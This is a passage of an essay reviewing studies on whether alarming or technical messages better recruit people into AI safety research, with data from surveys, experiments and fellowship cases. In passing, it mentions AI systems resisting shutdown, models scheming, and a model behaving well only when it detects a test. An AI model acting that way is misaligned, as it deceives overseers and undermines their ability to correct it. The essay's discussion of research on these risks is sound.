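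In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the audience's beliefs before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

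The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
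|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 (20%) | −4 points |

The only other person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also moved up.

All nine people with a little familiarity who changed their answer became more worried. If the event had been equally likely to push each person in either direction, all nine would have become more worried one time in 512. The evidence about experts is much weaker, because only two of the ten changed their answer. Both became less worried, which would happen by chance one time in four.

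The fact that none of the ten experts moved up also means little. Among people who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up. If experts did so at the same rate, a group of ten would still contain nobody who moved up about one time in twelve. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to weigh some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the experts had heard most of the arguments before.

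Before the event, people gave similar estimates however much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates than those who knew more, so the newcomers were not just catching up with better-informed people. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. After about an hour, they were both more worried and more certain, but nobody checked whether this lasted.

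Soares had a stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please a speaker but does not remove it. The study had no comparison group, and half the audience did not answer both surveys. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have felt they had known very little.

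The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction and their median estimate of the risk was already about 50%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on a similar question, which did not assume that companies carry on unimpeded. Only 13 of the 89 people in the audience were students, and another 13 were retired. People put off by talk of extinction probably stayed home, so the study provides almost no evidence about whom such talk repels.

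Newcomers may be easier to persuade on many subjects besides AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments in which adults wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and in the other it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading an expert's story did, but it made almost no difference among people who knew more. The effects in the satellite experiment were also larger among people who knew less, although that difference was clear only in comparison with people who wrote about something unrelated.

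If this is a general pattern, the Harvard newcomers may have moved only because the arguments were new to them. In that case, the fact that they moved would not be evidence that warnings about AI appeal to a particular kind of person.

### Asking the public to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested the messages on 1,063 people in the United States who had not signed up to hear about extinction.

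The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores about zero in this kind of test if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

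Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, the age group most relevant to fellowships, but still came only fourth out of six.

Each theme had three messages, so one message could change a theme's score a great deal. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. The low score for existential risk might also depend partly on which three messages represented it.

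A bigger problem for recruiters is that the test measures average appeal, while a fellowship needs only a few people. Suppose one person in a hundred finds a message about extinction so compelling that they would change careers, and the other ninety-nine find it silly. The message would rank last in this kind of test but could still be the best of the 18 for recruitment.

Signing a petition is also very different from spending years on research. Someone may think jobs are the best reason to call a politician and still find extinction the best reason to study alignment. The test took place in October 2025, almost a year before Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic, so the public may react differently now.

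Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid reminders of death, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. They write of people already in AI safety, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suspect that these people are unusually able to think about death and remain effective.

If they are right, warnings of extinction select for people who can keep a frightening idea in mind without being overwhelmed, which is close to the opposite of what critics fear. This is only an impression, and it may reflect survivorship bias, because people whom the warnings overwhelmed are less likely to be in the field to describe the experience.

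### Researchers reading about danger

Many of the people a technical fellowship most wants to attract already know a lot about machine learning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether a short reading would change such people's minds. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academic researchers, and roughly a tenth worked in AI safety.

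The participants first rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again:

- **Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine".** Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the main worries about alignment.
- **Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".** This well-known warning about technology deals mostly with dangers other than AI.
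- **Leopold Aschenbrenner, "Situational Awareness".** Field chose it as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
- **A news article from WIRED.** It describes a way to block the malicious use of AI and does not mention extinction. Field used it as the baseline.

Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most plausible and convincing.

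The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, so an even split would put about 22 in each group. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of frightening messages in health research. Asking people the same questions twice makes an experiment more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an average-sized effect.

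Even so, Field's experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct comparison of the two kinds of message. Aschenbrenner's text is dramatic and urgent, while the WIRED article resembles a technical framing because it describes a specific problem and a possible solution. Field noticed that the two texts drew similar responses despite their differences. The comparison is imperfect because the article was not written to interest anyone in research, and Field did not ask whether people would like to work on the problem.

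Some participants also explained what they disliked about their text. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to forecasts that extend a trend on a graph without considering that progress might level off. Both complaints are about evidence, so a calmer tone would not address them.

Participants who knew more about AI safety were generally more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests some experts may be sceptical because they have not read much about alignment. That may be so, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Field also invited some AI safety researchers, who are familiar with the ideas and worried, which would strengthen the pattern.

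An earlier survey compared more materials but did not randomise them. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, had about 28 randomly chosen authors from three major machine-learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

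Jacob Steinhardt's posts had the highest average liking score, at 5.7, followed by Vael Gates's talk at 5.4. Gates and Burns reported the rest of the results mainly as rankings, shown in the table below. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Text or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2= | 2 |
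| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 6= | 8 |

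The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. A reader of the survey calculated that chance would produce a gap of at least that size about 29% of the time. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more interesting. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by and for people in their field. Some researchers also wrote that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears or existential risk, and several wanted more empirical evidence.

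It is hard to tell which of these factors mattered. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were well-known machine-learning researchers who wrote in the usual style of their field, while Carlsmith is a philosopher who made a philosophical argument about catastrophe. The participants could see the authors' names. They may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they respected him, because the content was technical, or because the posts say little about catastrophe and so contain less to dispute.

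A study could separate the first two explanations by removing the names from the texts, or by showing each text to some people under a prominent researcher's name and to others under an unknown one. If Carlsmith's talk did much better under a famous name, status would explain part of its low rank. The study would also need a technical text that argues strongly for the danger of extinction, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish the effect of a text's style from the effect of its conclusion.

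Two of the eight introductions do not fit the usual combination, and both did reasonably well. Russell is a famous AI researcher, but his text is a general warning, and it finished in the middle. Gates is not an AI researcher, and Gates's talk is about alignment and the risks of advanced AI, yet it came second. Discussing danger evidently did not always put the researchers off. Gates's talk reports what other machine-learning researchers think, so it may have addressed the researchers' doubts better than an outsider's essay would.

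Two features of the survey make that second place less certain. Participants probably knew that Gates was running it and would pay them, though Gates thought this made little difference because they seemed happy to criticise. Everyone also received the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk just before Cotra's essay, so someone Carlsmith had annoyed might have been less patient with Cotra's related argument.

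None of the three questions measured persuasion, since a researcher can enjoy an article and agree with all of it without changing what they do. One commenter pointed out that the better-liked texts were often less forceful about extinction, and worried that gentler introductions might lead people to less relevant work.

### What lasts after a conversation

Gates's talk was based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Almost all of them had submitted papers to major machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments and asked whether they seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have a reason to prevent people from shutting them off.

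Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had lastingly changed their beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new in their work. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 82 replied. Of these, 51% said their beliefs had lastingly changed, and 15%, or about 12 people, said they had done something new.

These figures are high for a single conversation, but they come from one-word answers that researchers gave to the person they had talked with, and some may have wanted to be polite. "A lasting effect" could also mean that someone became less worried. There was no comparison group, and the follow-up took place before ChatGPT came out, when fewer researchers had thought about these questions.

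Gates could hardly predict whom the interviews would affect. Knowing a researcher's timelines or view of the arguments did not help. The best predictor was whether the researcher reported a change of mind during the interview. Gates thought the effect might have lasted longer among people new to AI safety, which would fit the Harvard results, but found it hard to tell.

In the interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments also tended to come from higher-ranked universities, the opposite of what one would expect if arguments about dangerous AI mostly drove away the strongest researchers. This is only a hint about ability, since the correlation was moderate (0.37, among 67 people) and Gates examined many relationships without adjusting for the number of tests, so some would look significant by chance.

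Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of them wanted to learn more about the problem first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that people who present the danger to researchers should also offer specific projects close to the researchers' current work. Research on fear appeals supports similar advice.

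None of the people who later did something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. The numbers are small, and Gates did not ask everyone whether they were interested. But stated interest may be a poor guide to what people do months later, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people what they would be willing to do.

### Familiar with the warning or with the technology

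These studies define "expert" differently. In Kestin and Soares's Harvard study, it meant someone who claimed expert-level familiarity with arguments about existential risk. In Field's survey, it meant someone with training or experience in machine learning. A professor who builds image-recognition systems but has never read about existential risk would therefore count as an expert in Field's survey but a newcomer in the Harvard study.

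It is risky to conclude that warnings persuade novices but not experts. The Harvard results suggest that a warning changes people's beliefs most when they have heard little about the subject before. In Field's experiment, a few minutes of reading did not detectably change the beliefs of participants, most of whom knew machine learning well. But many of them knew little about AI safety, and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. By the Harvard standard, some of these participants were newcomers, yet their beliefs still barely changed.

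Knowing the technology may make people harder to persuade, or a short text may be less persuasive than an hour-long lecture by a persuasive speaker. The interviews slightly favour the second explanation, since about half of the researchers who replied reported a lasting effect after a long conversation. But the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. That would require giving the same talk to programmers and to other people, some familiar with the arguments and some not.

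By late 2026, a computer science student has probably already heard that AI might kill everyone. If warnings mostly persuade people who have not heard them before, a fellowship that repeats one in an advertisement may change few beliefs. The warning could still affect who applies by giving readers an impression of what the work and the people would be like. A survey about the probability of extinction would not measure that effect.

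None of the studies recorded who applied for or entered AI safety work. They also did not measure neuroticism before people saw a message, so they cannot show whether warnings attract anxious people. The Harvard averages count a retired accountant who moves from 50% to 70% the same as a programmer who does, although only the programmer is likely to apply for a technical fellowship.

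## Choosing between alarm and technical curiosity

Even if recruiters knew exactly whom each message persuades, they could still be unsure which to use, because people in the field disagree about what kind of researcher it needs. Those who prefer a technical framing mostly think curious people do better research. Those who prefer alarm think recruiters should say what they believe, and worry that people drawn by technical puzzles will choose the wrong problems to work on.

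### Two futures for the field

In September 2023, during a debate about whether to campaign for a pause in AI development, Richard Ngo described two directions the AI safety community might take. In one, it becomes the place where people know most about the newest models. Talented young machine-learning researchers keep turning up because they want to talk about the models with equally obsessed people, and they learn the main ideas of alignment along the way. They build demonstrations for fun and develop a feel for how models behave, which later helps their research. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to make it work.

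In the other, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most capable researchers. Members assume that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking the problem seriously. Campaigners exaggerate the risks of present models and oppose useful safety research because it might help AI companies, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Ngo had already seen small signs of this. Someone had compared a friend of his unfavourably with Hitler, and other people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT in case it added to the problem.

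Ngo admitted exaggerating both scenarios. He asked people to consider how campaigning might affect the field's culture, but did not ask anyone to stop. His premise was that people find it much easier to do great research when they find the problem itself gripping and enjoy working on it.

Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and disclosed this in a note soon after a reader asked him to. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and more cynical again after leaving. An AI company would probably prefer a safety community that enjoys using its models to one that protests outside its offices. But Ngo later criticised the field for putting fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so he was not simply an opponent of public engagement. His employer also doesn't determine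 whether his premise about research is true.

Critics pointed out that the two stories could just as easily be reversed. The happy researchers might make slow progress, fail to prevent a disaster, and attract more talent to making AI more capable. The protesters might build a broad coalition and win new laws and international agreements, as climate campaigners helped direct huge sums to clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewables, but he thought alignment was harder to speed up this way because money is less of an obstacle and progress is harder to measure.

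Others called this a false choice, arguing that people can believe what activists get right and reject what they get wrong, and that running a campaign can be as absorbing as research. Later events fit this reply fairly well, since both sides of the field grew at once. By early 2026, safety research was popular in universities and protesters were gathering outside Anthropic's office, though Transformer put their number between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Nobody knows how many researchers the campaigning attracted or put off.

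### Whom talk of extinction may exclude

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that presenting AI safety as an effort to prevent extinction may shut out researchers who are committed to safe AI but approach it differently. They also worry that people who doubt forecasts of extinction will resist safety measures in general.

To find out how much other safety work exists, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They also followed references to and from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". From nearly 2,800 results they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled pictures in an image classifier's training data. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included work on interpretability, the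 study of what goes on inside a model. The smallest group dealt with systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and it included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

Many people evidently work on making AI reliable without mentioning extinction. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not measure whether talk of extinction had kept anyone out of the field. Their method also favoured a broad picture of the field, because they searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where many people who fear extinction publish.

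Someone who prefers alarm could read the same results as a warning. If the field recruits people who like technical problems, it may get a lot of research on mislabelled pictures and very little on systems that resist being switched off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would answer that the two kinds of work share many methods, so the first can help with the second. That is plausible for some topics, such as stopping an attacker from fooling a model, but less so for others.

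### Whether curious people do better research

Nobody seems to have compared the motives of AI safety researchers with the quality of their work, but studies of other technical jobs offer relevant evidence. In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) studied 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates doing research and development at US companies. In 2001, the participants rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 to 4. In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years.

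People who scored one standard deviation higher on wanting intellectual challenge and independence had about 19% more patent applications. For wanting a good salary, the figure was about 16%. Wanting to contribute to society made no clear difference.

When Sauermann and Cohen adjusted for hours worked, the figures for motives hardly changed, so people who love a challenge don't seem to produce more applications just by working longer. Hours still mattered, as the model predicted 87% more applications for someone who worked 59 hours a week than for someone who worked 40. Sauermann and Cohen suspect that motives affect which projects people choose and how they think about them. When they compared people within the same company, the link with challenge stayed strong, but the link with salary weakened by about half.

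This gives Ngo's premise some support, though taken literally it would also support job advertisements that emphasize salary. Patents are also a poor measure of the work a public-spirited researcher might choose. Companies apply for patents on things they may be able to sell, but a safety researcher who discovers that a model is deceiving its users would probably publish the result instead.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. The five-year period over which patents were counted began before the first survey, so success may have given some people a taste for challenge. Sauermann and Cohen found little sign of this. Most people gave similar answers in both surveys, and changes in their motives were unrelated to their patents.

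People who rated challenge highly also tended to rate contributing to society highly, with a correlation of 0.32, so a message that attracts curious people doesn't have to put off those who want to do good.

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reviewed four decades of research. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Quality probably matters more in alignment research, where one good idea may be worth more than a hundred mediocre papers. But the incentives in these studies were rewards such as bonuses, which are very different from wanting to prevent a catastrophe.

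Grant and Berry (2011), in *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention*, looked more directly at how interest and the wish to help others work together. Some earlier studies had found that people who enjoy their work are more creative, but others, including one of scientists, had found no clear link. To explain these mixed results, Grant and Berry suggested that interest draws people towards whatever is new, even though much of it is trivial, and that people who also want to help someone have a reason to ask which of their ideas would be useful.

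They first surveyed 90 security officers at an American military base, and nine months later asked supervisors to rate the officers' creativity. Among officers who cared a lot about helping others, those who enjoyed the work more were also rated more creative, by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of enjoyment. Among officers who cared less about helping, enjoyment made no difference. A survey of 111 employees at a water treatment plant found almost the same pattern.

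Surveys like these cannot show what caused the pattern, so Grant and Berry also ran an experiment. They had 100 students choose between a "music study" described as fun and a "recording study" described as boring, and all of them chose the fun one. Half were told they would get their choice, and the other half were told that it was full and that they would have to do the boring one. Both groups then did the same task, which was to suggest ways for a local band to make more money.

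Some students in each group read that the band's CD sales had fallen by 92% and that its members were struggling to support their families. The others read that sales had fallen by 7% and that the members had successful careers outside music. Two people with music business experience, who did not know about the different groups, rated how creative the suggestions were from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

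| | Band comfortable | Band in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Task described as boring | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Task described as interesting | 3.81 | 4.96 |

Neither an interesting task nor the band's troubles helped on its own, but students who had both did clearly better than the rest.

If the band's troubles count as mildly alarming, this experiment resembles a test of a message that combines danger with an interesting problem. It was small, with about 25 students in each group and a single short task. Students who had just lost their first choice may have been annoyed as well as bored. Grant and Berry also assigned the descriptions at random to people who had already signed up, so the experiment can show how a description affects people's work but not who would have volunteered after reading it.

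In the description of the struggling band, the singer also said that the band was close to success if it could stay profitable for another four months. This gave students a reason to think that a good idea would help, whereas "we are all going to die" gives readers no such reason.

Mission motivation may matter most when the work is dull. Among factory workers in Mexico, the wish to support a family made up for a lack of interest in the job. Research on employees in general suggests that enjoying a job better predicts well-being, while believing it matters better predicts performance. Even a fascinating project includes weeks of checking data and fixing broken code, and people who came only out of curiosity may give up then.

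### Saying what one believes

The simplest argument for an alarming message is that the recruiter thinks it is true. Suppose a fellowship's director believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. If the advertisement mentions only interesting puzzles, applicants have to make a career decision without knowing the main reason the fellowship exists. Some fellows would learn the director's real view in their first week and could reasonably feel tricked. That would also confirm the suspicions of academics who already think the field recruits like a religion.

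A recruiter for an AI safety organization can lead with the technical problems without hiding anything, just as a hospital advertising for surgeons does not usually begin with the number of patients who die. The advertisement can mention the risk of extinction further down, or link to a page where the organization's director explains it. This approach becomes dishonest if the director conceals a belief that AI could cause extinction, or dodges the question when an applicant asks.

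Honesty also limits how alarming a message can be. A director who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die should not write that everyone is going to die. Ngo disliked the phrase "we all die" because he thought nobody had good enough grounds for such confidence. He could imagine a wide range of futures for humanity, some of them good, even if a misaligned AI took power. A fellowship whose mentors disagree about the danger could give the range of their estimates instead of presenting one person's estimate as everyone's.

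Believing that AI is dangerous does not justify every way of saying so. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, took up the cause of AI safety after reading a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him as director of public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down once they understood the risk.

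Alarming messages also convey urgency, which is useful if the work is urgent. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that this is like three years elsewhere. If he is right, a message that leaves readers thinking they have plenty of time may lead them to plan badly. Whether someone should hurry also depends on how long the necessary skills take to learn.

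### Interesting problems and important ones

A field can grow by training people who already care about its purpose or by attracting people who already have the skills. Some of the skilled people will come to care about the purpose, and hardly anyone objects to recruiting them. The worry is about people who join only because the problems are interesting or the field has become respectable. If money and prestige move towards easier topics, they have little reason not to follow. After a few years they are choosing fellows and reviewing papers, and the whole field may have drifted. A commenter on Gates and Burns's survey had a similar worry about gentle introductions.

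Interpretability research has attracted many newcomers, so it is a good place to look for this kind of drift. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of the field "misguided". Some language researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe lightheartedly attributed the topic's popularity to students needing advisors, funders needing grant recipients, and free pizza.

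This supports the argument for alarm less than it first seems to, because Hendrycks attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them, who talk a great deal about the dangers of AI. People with a sense of mission can evidently follow fashion too. Ngo, who also takes the danger seriously, counted interpretability among the most valuable kinds of alignment research. When people with the same fears disagree this much about which problems matter, it is hard to say that a curious newcomer has chosen the wrong one.

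A fellowship can also influence the choice by admitting people for their curiosity and ability, then having experienced mentors pick the problems, at least for the first project. This works only if the mentors choose well and the fellows still care about those problems when they later choose their own.

A related objection is that people drawn to AI safety only by curiosity may leave to make AI more capable. Many of the problems in that work are just as interesting, and the pay is usually much better than in a university. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Most MATS alumni stay in AI safety, but nobody has published figures on what first attracted those who left. Programs like MATS could easily ask applicants why they applied and compare their answers with where they work three years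 later.

Respectability also attracts people the field would want. Some researchers care about the danger but do not want their colleagues to think they are strange, so they wait until the subject seems normal. A technical framing gives them a way to join.

### Warning conscientious people away

Some alarming messages include calls to stay away from the companies that build AI. *Devil's Advocate*, a short online essay, warns that this can backfire. It was partly a reply to Nate Soares's request that people stop making AI more capable.

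Even if the work is dangerous and conscientious people are the most likely to heed the warning, the effect of their absence depends on how many others can do the work. If there are only a few, the work slows down, or even stops when the field is still very small. But if the field already has enough people to keep going, the main result may be that those who remain are less conscientious.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of them conscientious, and a warning persuades 20 of those 30 to leave. If the company cannot replace them, it has 80 researchers and works more slowly. If it replaces them with people who ignored the warning and are not especially conscientious, it works as fast as before but has 10 conscientious researchers instead of 30. Real companies probably fall somewhere in between, since replacements take time to find and may be less able.

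*Devil's Advocate* argues that the leading companies already have enough people, and so encourages thoughtful researchers to join them. One response is that joining makes sense only if a company has a real chance of building AI safely. Otherwise, a few more careful employees will make no difference and would do better to work elsewhere. Soares seems to think the companies have no such chance.

A conscientious employee can run a test that others would skip, or warn the public, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did while still working at Anthropic. So it seems too strong to object that conscientiousness doesn't help anyone build safe AI, and only makes people more willing to refuse the work and lose their jobs. But employees have limited influence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers mostly cared about how research would look to outsiders, and that this affected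 which projects people were willing to start.

A fellowship has a practical reason to be careful with its messaging, because many of the jobs its fellows might later want are at AI companies. It can describe the technology as dangerous without suggesting that every decent person should avoid the companies that build it.

When an alarming message puts off a careful sceptic, a popular AI safety fellowship gives the place to someone else. If that person is more easily convinced, the programme is still full but has fewer people who would notice a weak argument.

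### Alarmed people who built AI

Alarm has also inspired people to build advanced AI. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the danger to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared this to people terrified of climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. He thought this should make anyone suspect something had gone wrong.

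Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is dangerous could conclude that they should build it first, if they also expect others to build it soon whatever happens and believe that they would be more careful. The warning supplies only the belief that superintelligence is dangerous, but it makes the other two beliefs seem much more important.

This weakens the claim that alarm keeps people working on safety. A researcher may move to a company out of curiosity about its problems, or start one out of alarm at the stakes. Starting one is rarer but can matter far more. However, many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer. We also don't know what would have happened without alarmed founders. Other people might have built similar models a little later and spent less on making them safe.

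Founders are also unusual people, with access to money and a lot of confidence, so a fellowship that advertises for junior researchers is unlikely to recruit the next founder. But it could reduce the risk by describing what it wants people to do about the danger, so that readers do not have to work out their own response.

The most extreme response so far came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat run by PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. Millions of people had heard similar warnings by then, so one suspect's case is very weak evidence about who applies for research fellowships. Transformer pointed out that decades of dire warnings about climate change have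 not led to comparable violence against oil executives.

### Stating the danger along with a problem to solve

A recruiter can present both the danger and the technical problem. For example, an advertisement might read: "Some of us think there is a one in three chance that AI will kill everyone, and others think it is one in fifty. One reason for worry is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. We have trained a small model to do this. Can you find out which clues it uses?"

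The advertisement's writers admit that they disagree, and they give readers an exercise they could begin that evening. They also explain why the exercise matters, which would be unclear from the puzzle alone. The advertisement is doom-framed because it begins with extinction. If the same content began with the puzzle and ended with the estimates, the framing would be technical. Nobody has tested whether the order affects who applies.

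The evidence for combining alarm and technical curiosity is mostly indirect. It comes from Grant and Berry's experiment, health warnings that recommended an effective action, and the researchers who told Gates they wanted a specific question to work on.

Grant and Berry give another reason to be specific. In the water-plant survey and the experiment, people who wanted to help others were more likely to imagine those others' point of view. This seemed to explain why, among people who wanted to help, those more interested in the work had more creative ideas. Grant and Berry expect this effect to be weaker when people have no contact with those they are helping. Humanity as a whole is a very anonymous beneficiary, so the advertisement might do better if it also mentioned the people waiting for the answer, such as a team that has to decide next month whether a new model is safe to release.

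A mixed message still has some of the weaknesses of its parts. The recruiter may choose a problem because it can be done in an evening, even if it isn't important. If the problem's connection to extinction is weak, a careful reader will notice and may trust the rest of the message less. People who think good alignment research takes years of failed ideas, such as John Wentworth, might also object that a puzzle that takes an evening misrepresents the job.

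The advertisement's first sentence would probably still put off some curious programmers. If the advertisement were purely technical, they would learn what their colleagues believe only after arriving. Some would then leave, having taken a place that another applicant wanted. Others might stay, because by then they would know the work and the people and could judge the argument about extinction for themselves.

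## Advising someone who wants to switch careers quickly

Someone who reads an advertisement like that one and believes its first sentence may want to leave university, quit a job or move to Berkeley right away. They may well ask the people who placed the advertisement whether that is wise.

### Reports of hurried switches

The clearest press account is of Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which retells the Forbes interviews, Blair works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and does not plan to return to MIT. She was alarmed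 and in a hurry, but she found a job in the field. Landymore does not report what first persuaded her.

*College life with short AGI timelines*, an essay by a recent Harvard graduate, gives the only count of students who left university or took leave because of AGI. It estimates around ten in Boston over three years, compared with more than 100 students there who are considering AI safety work. This is one well-connected person's estimate, and nobody has published what became of the ten. A count of dropouts also misses students who stay enrolled but make more time for AI safety. The graduate would probably have left too, but as an international student needed a degree to stay in the United States. Instead, the graduate designed a major with few time-consuming requirements, which freed hundreds of hours for AI safety.

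Some people feel the same pressure but haven't decided what to do. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student who had finished one year of university reported putting about 65% of full effort into courses in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected about 15% in the next. The student had no concrete plan beyond working as a generalist in AI safety. A belief in short timelines was among the main reasons for considering leaving, but the student called that belief "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to think hard about it first. The student also worried about being too intellectually immature to contribute to a very hard problem.

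Another case comes from the Generator Residency, a programme held in the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a Berkeley office where people from many AI safety organisations work. One resident arrived with good connections and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path and gave up some of the AI safety work they were already doing. Another resident, who described the case that August, doubted that workload alone explained it. The first resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in Berkeley people talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties.

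The evidence consists of only one student in the press, one rough count, one person who was still undecided and one burnout described by a colleague. Reporters are more likely to write about a student who leaves MIT for fear of extinction than about one who finishes a degree and then applies for a fellowship. The cases show that hurried switches happen and can go well or badly, but not how often, or whether doom-framed messages cause more of them.

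### What awaits people who switch

A fellowship usually gives a newcomer a few months of work. Under the terms in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, even a fellow who gets the longest extension has to find something else after about 15 months.

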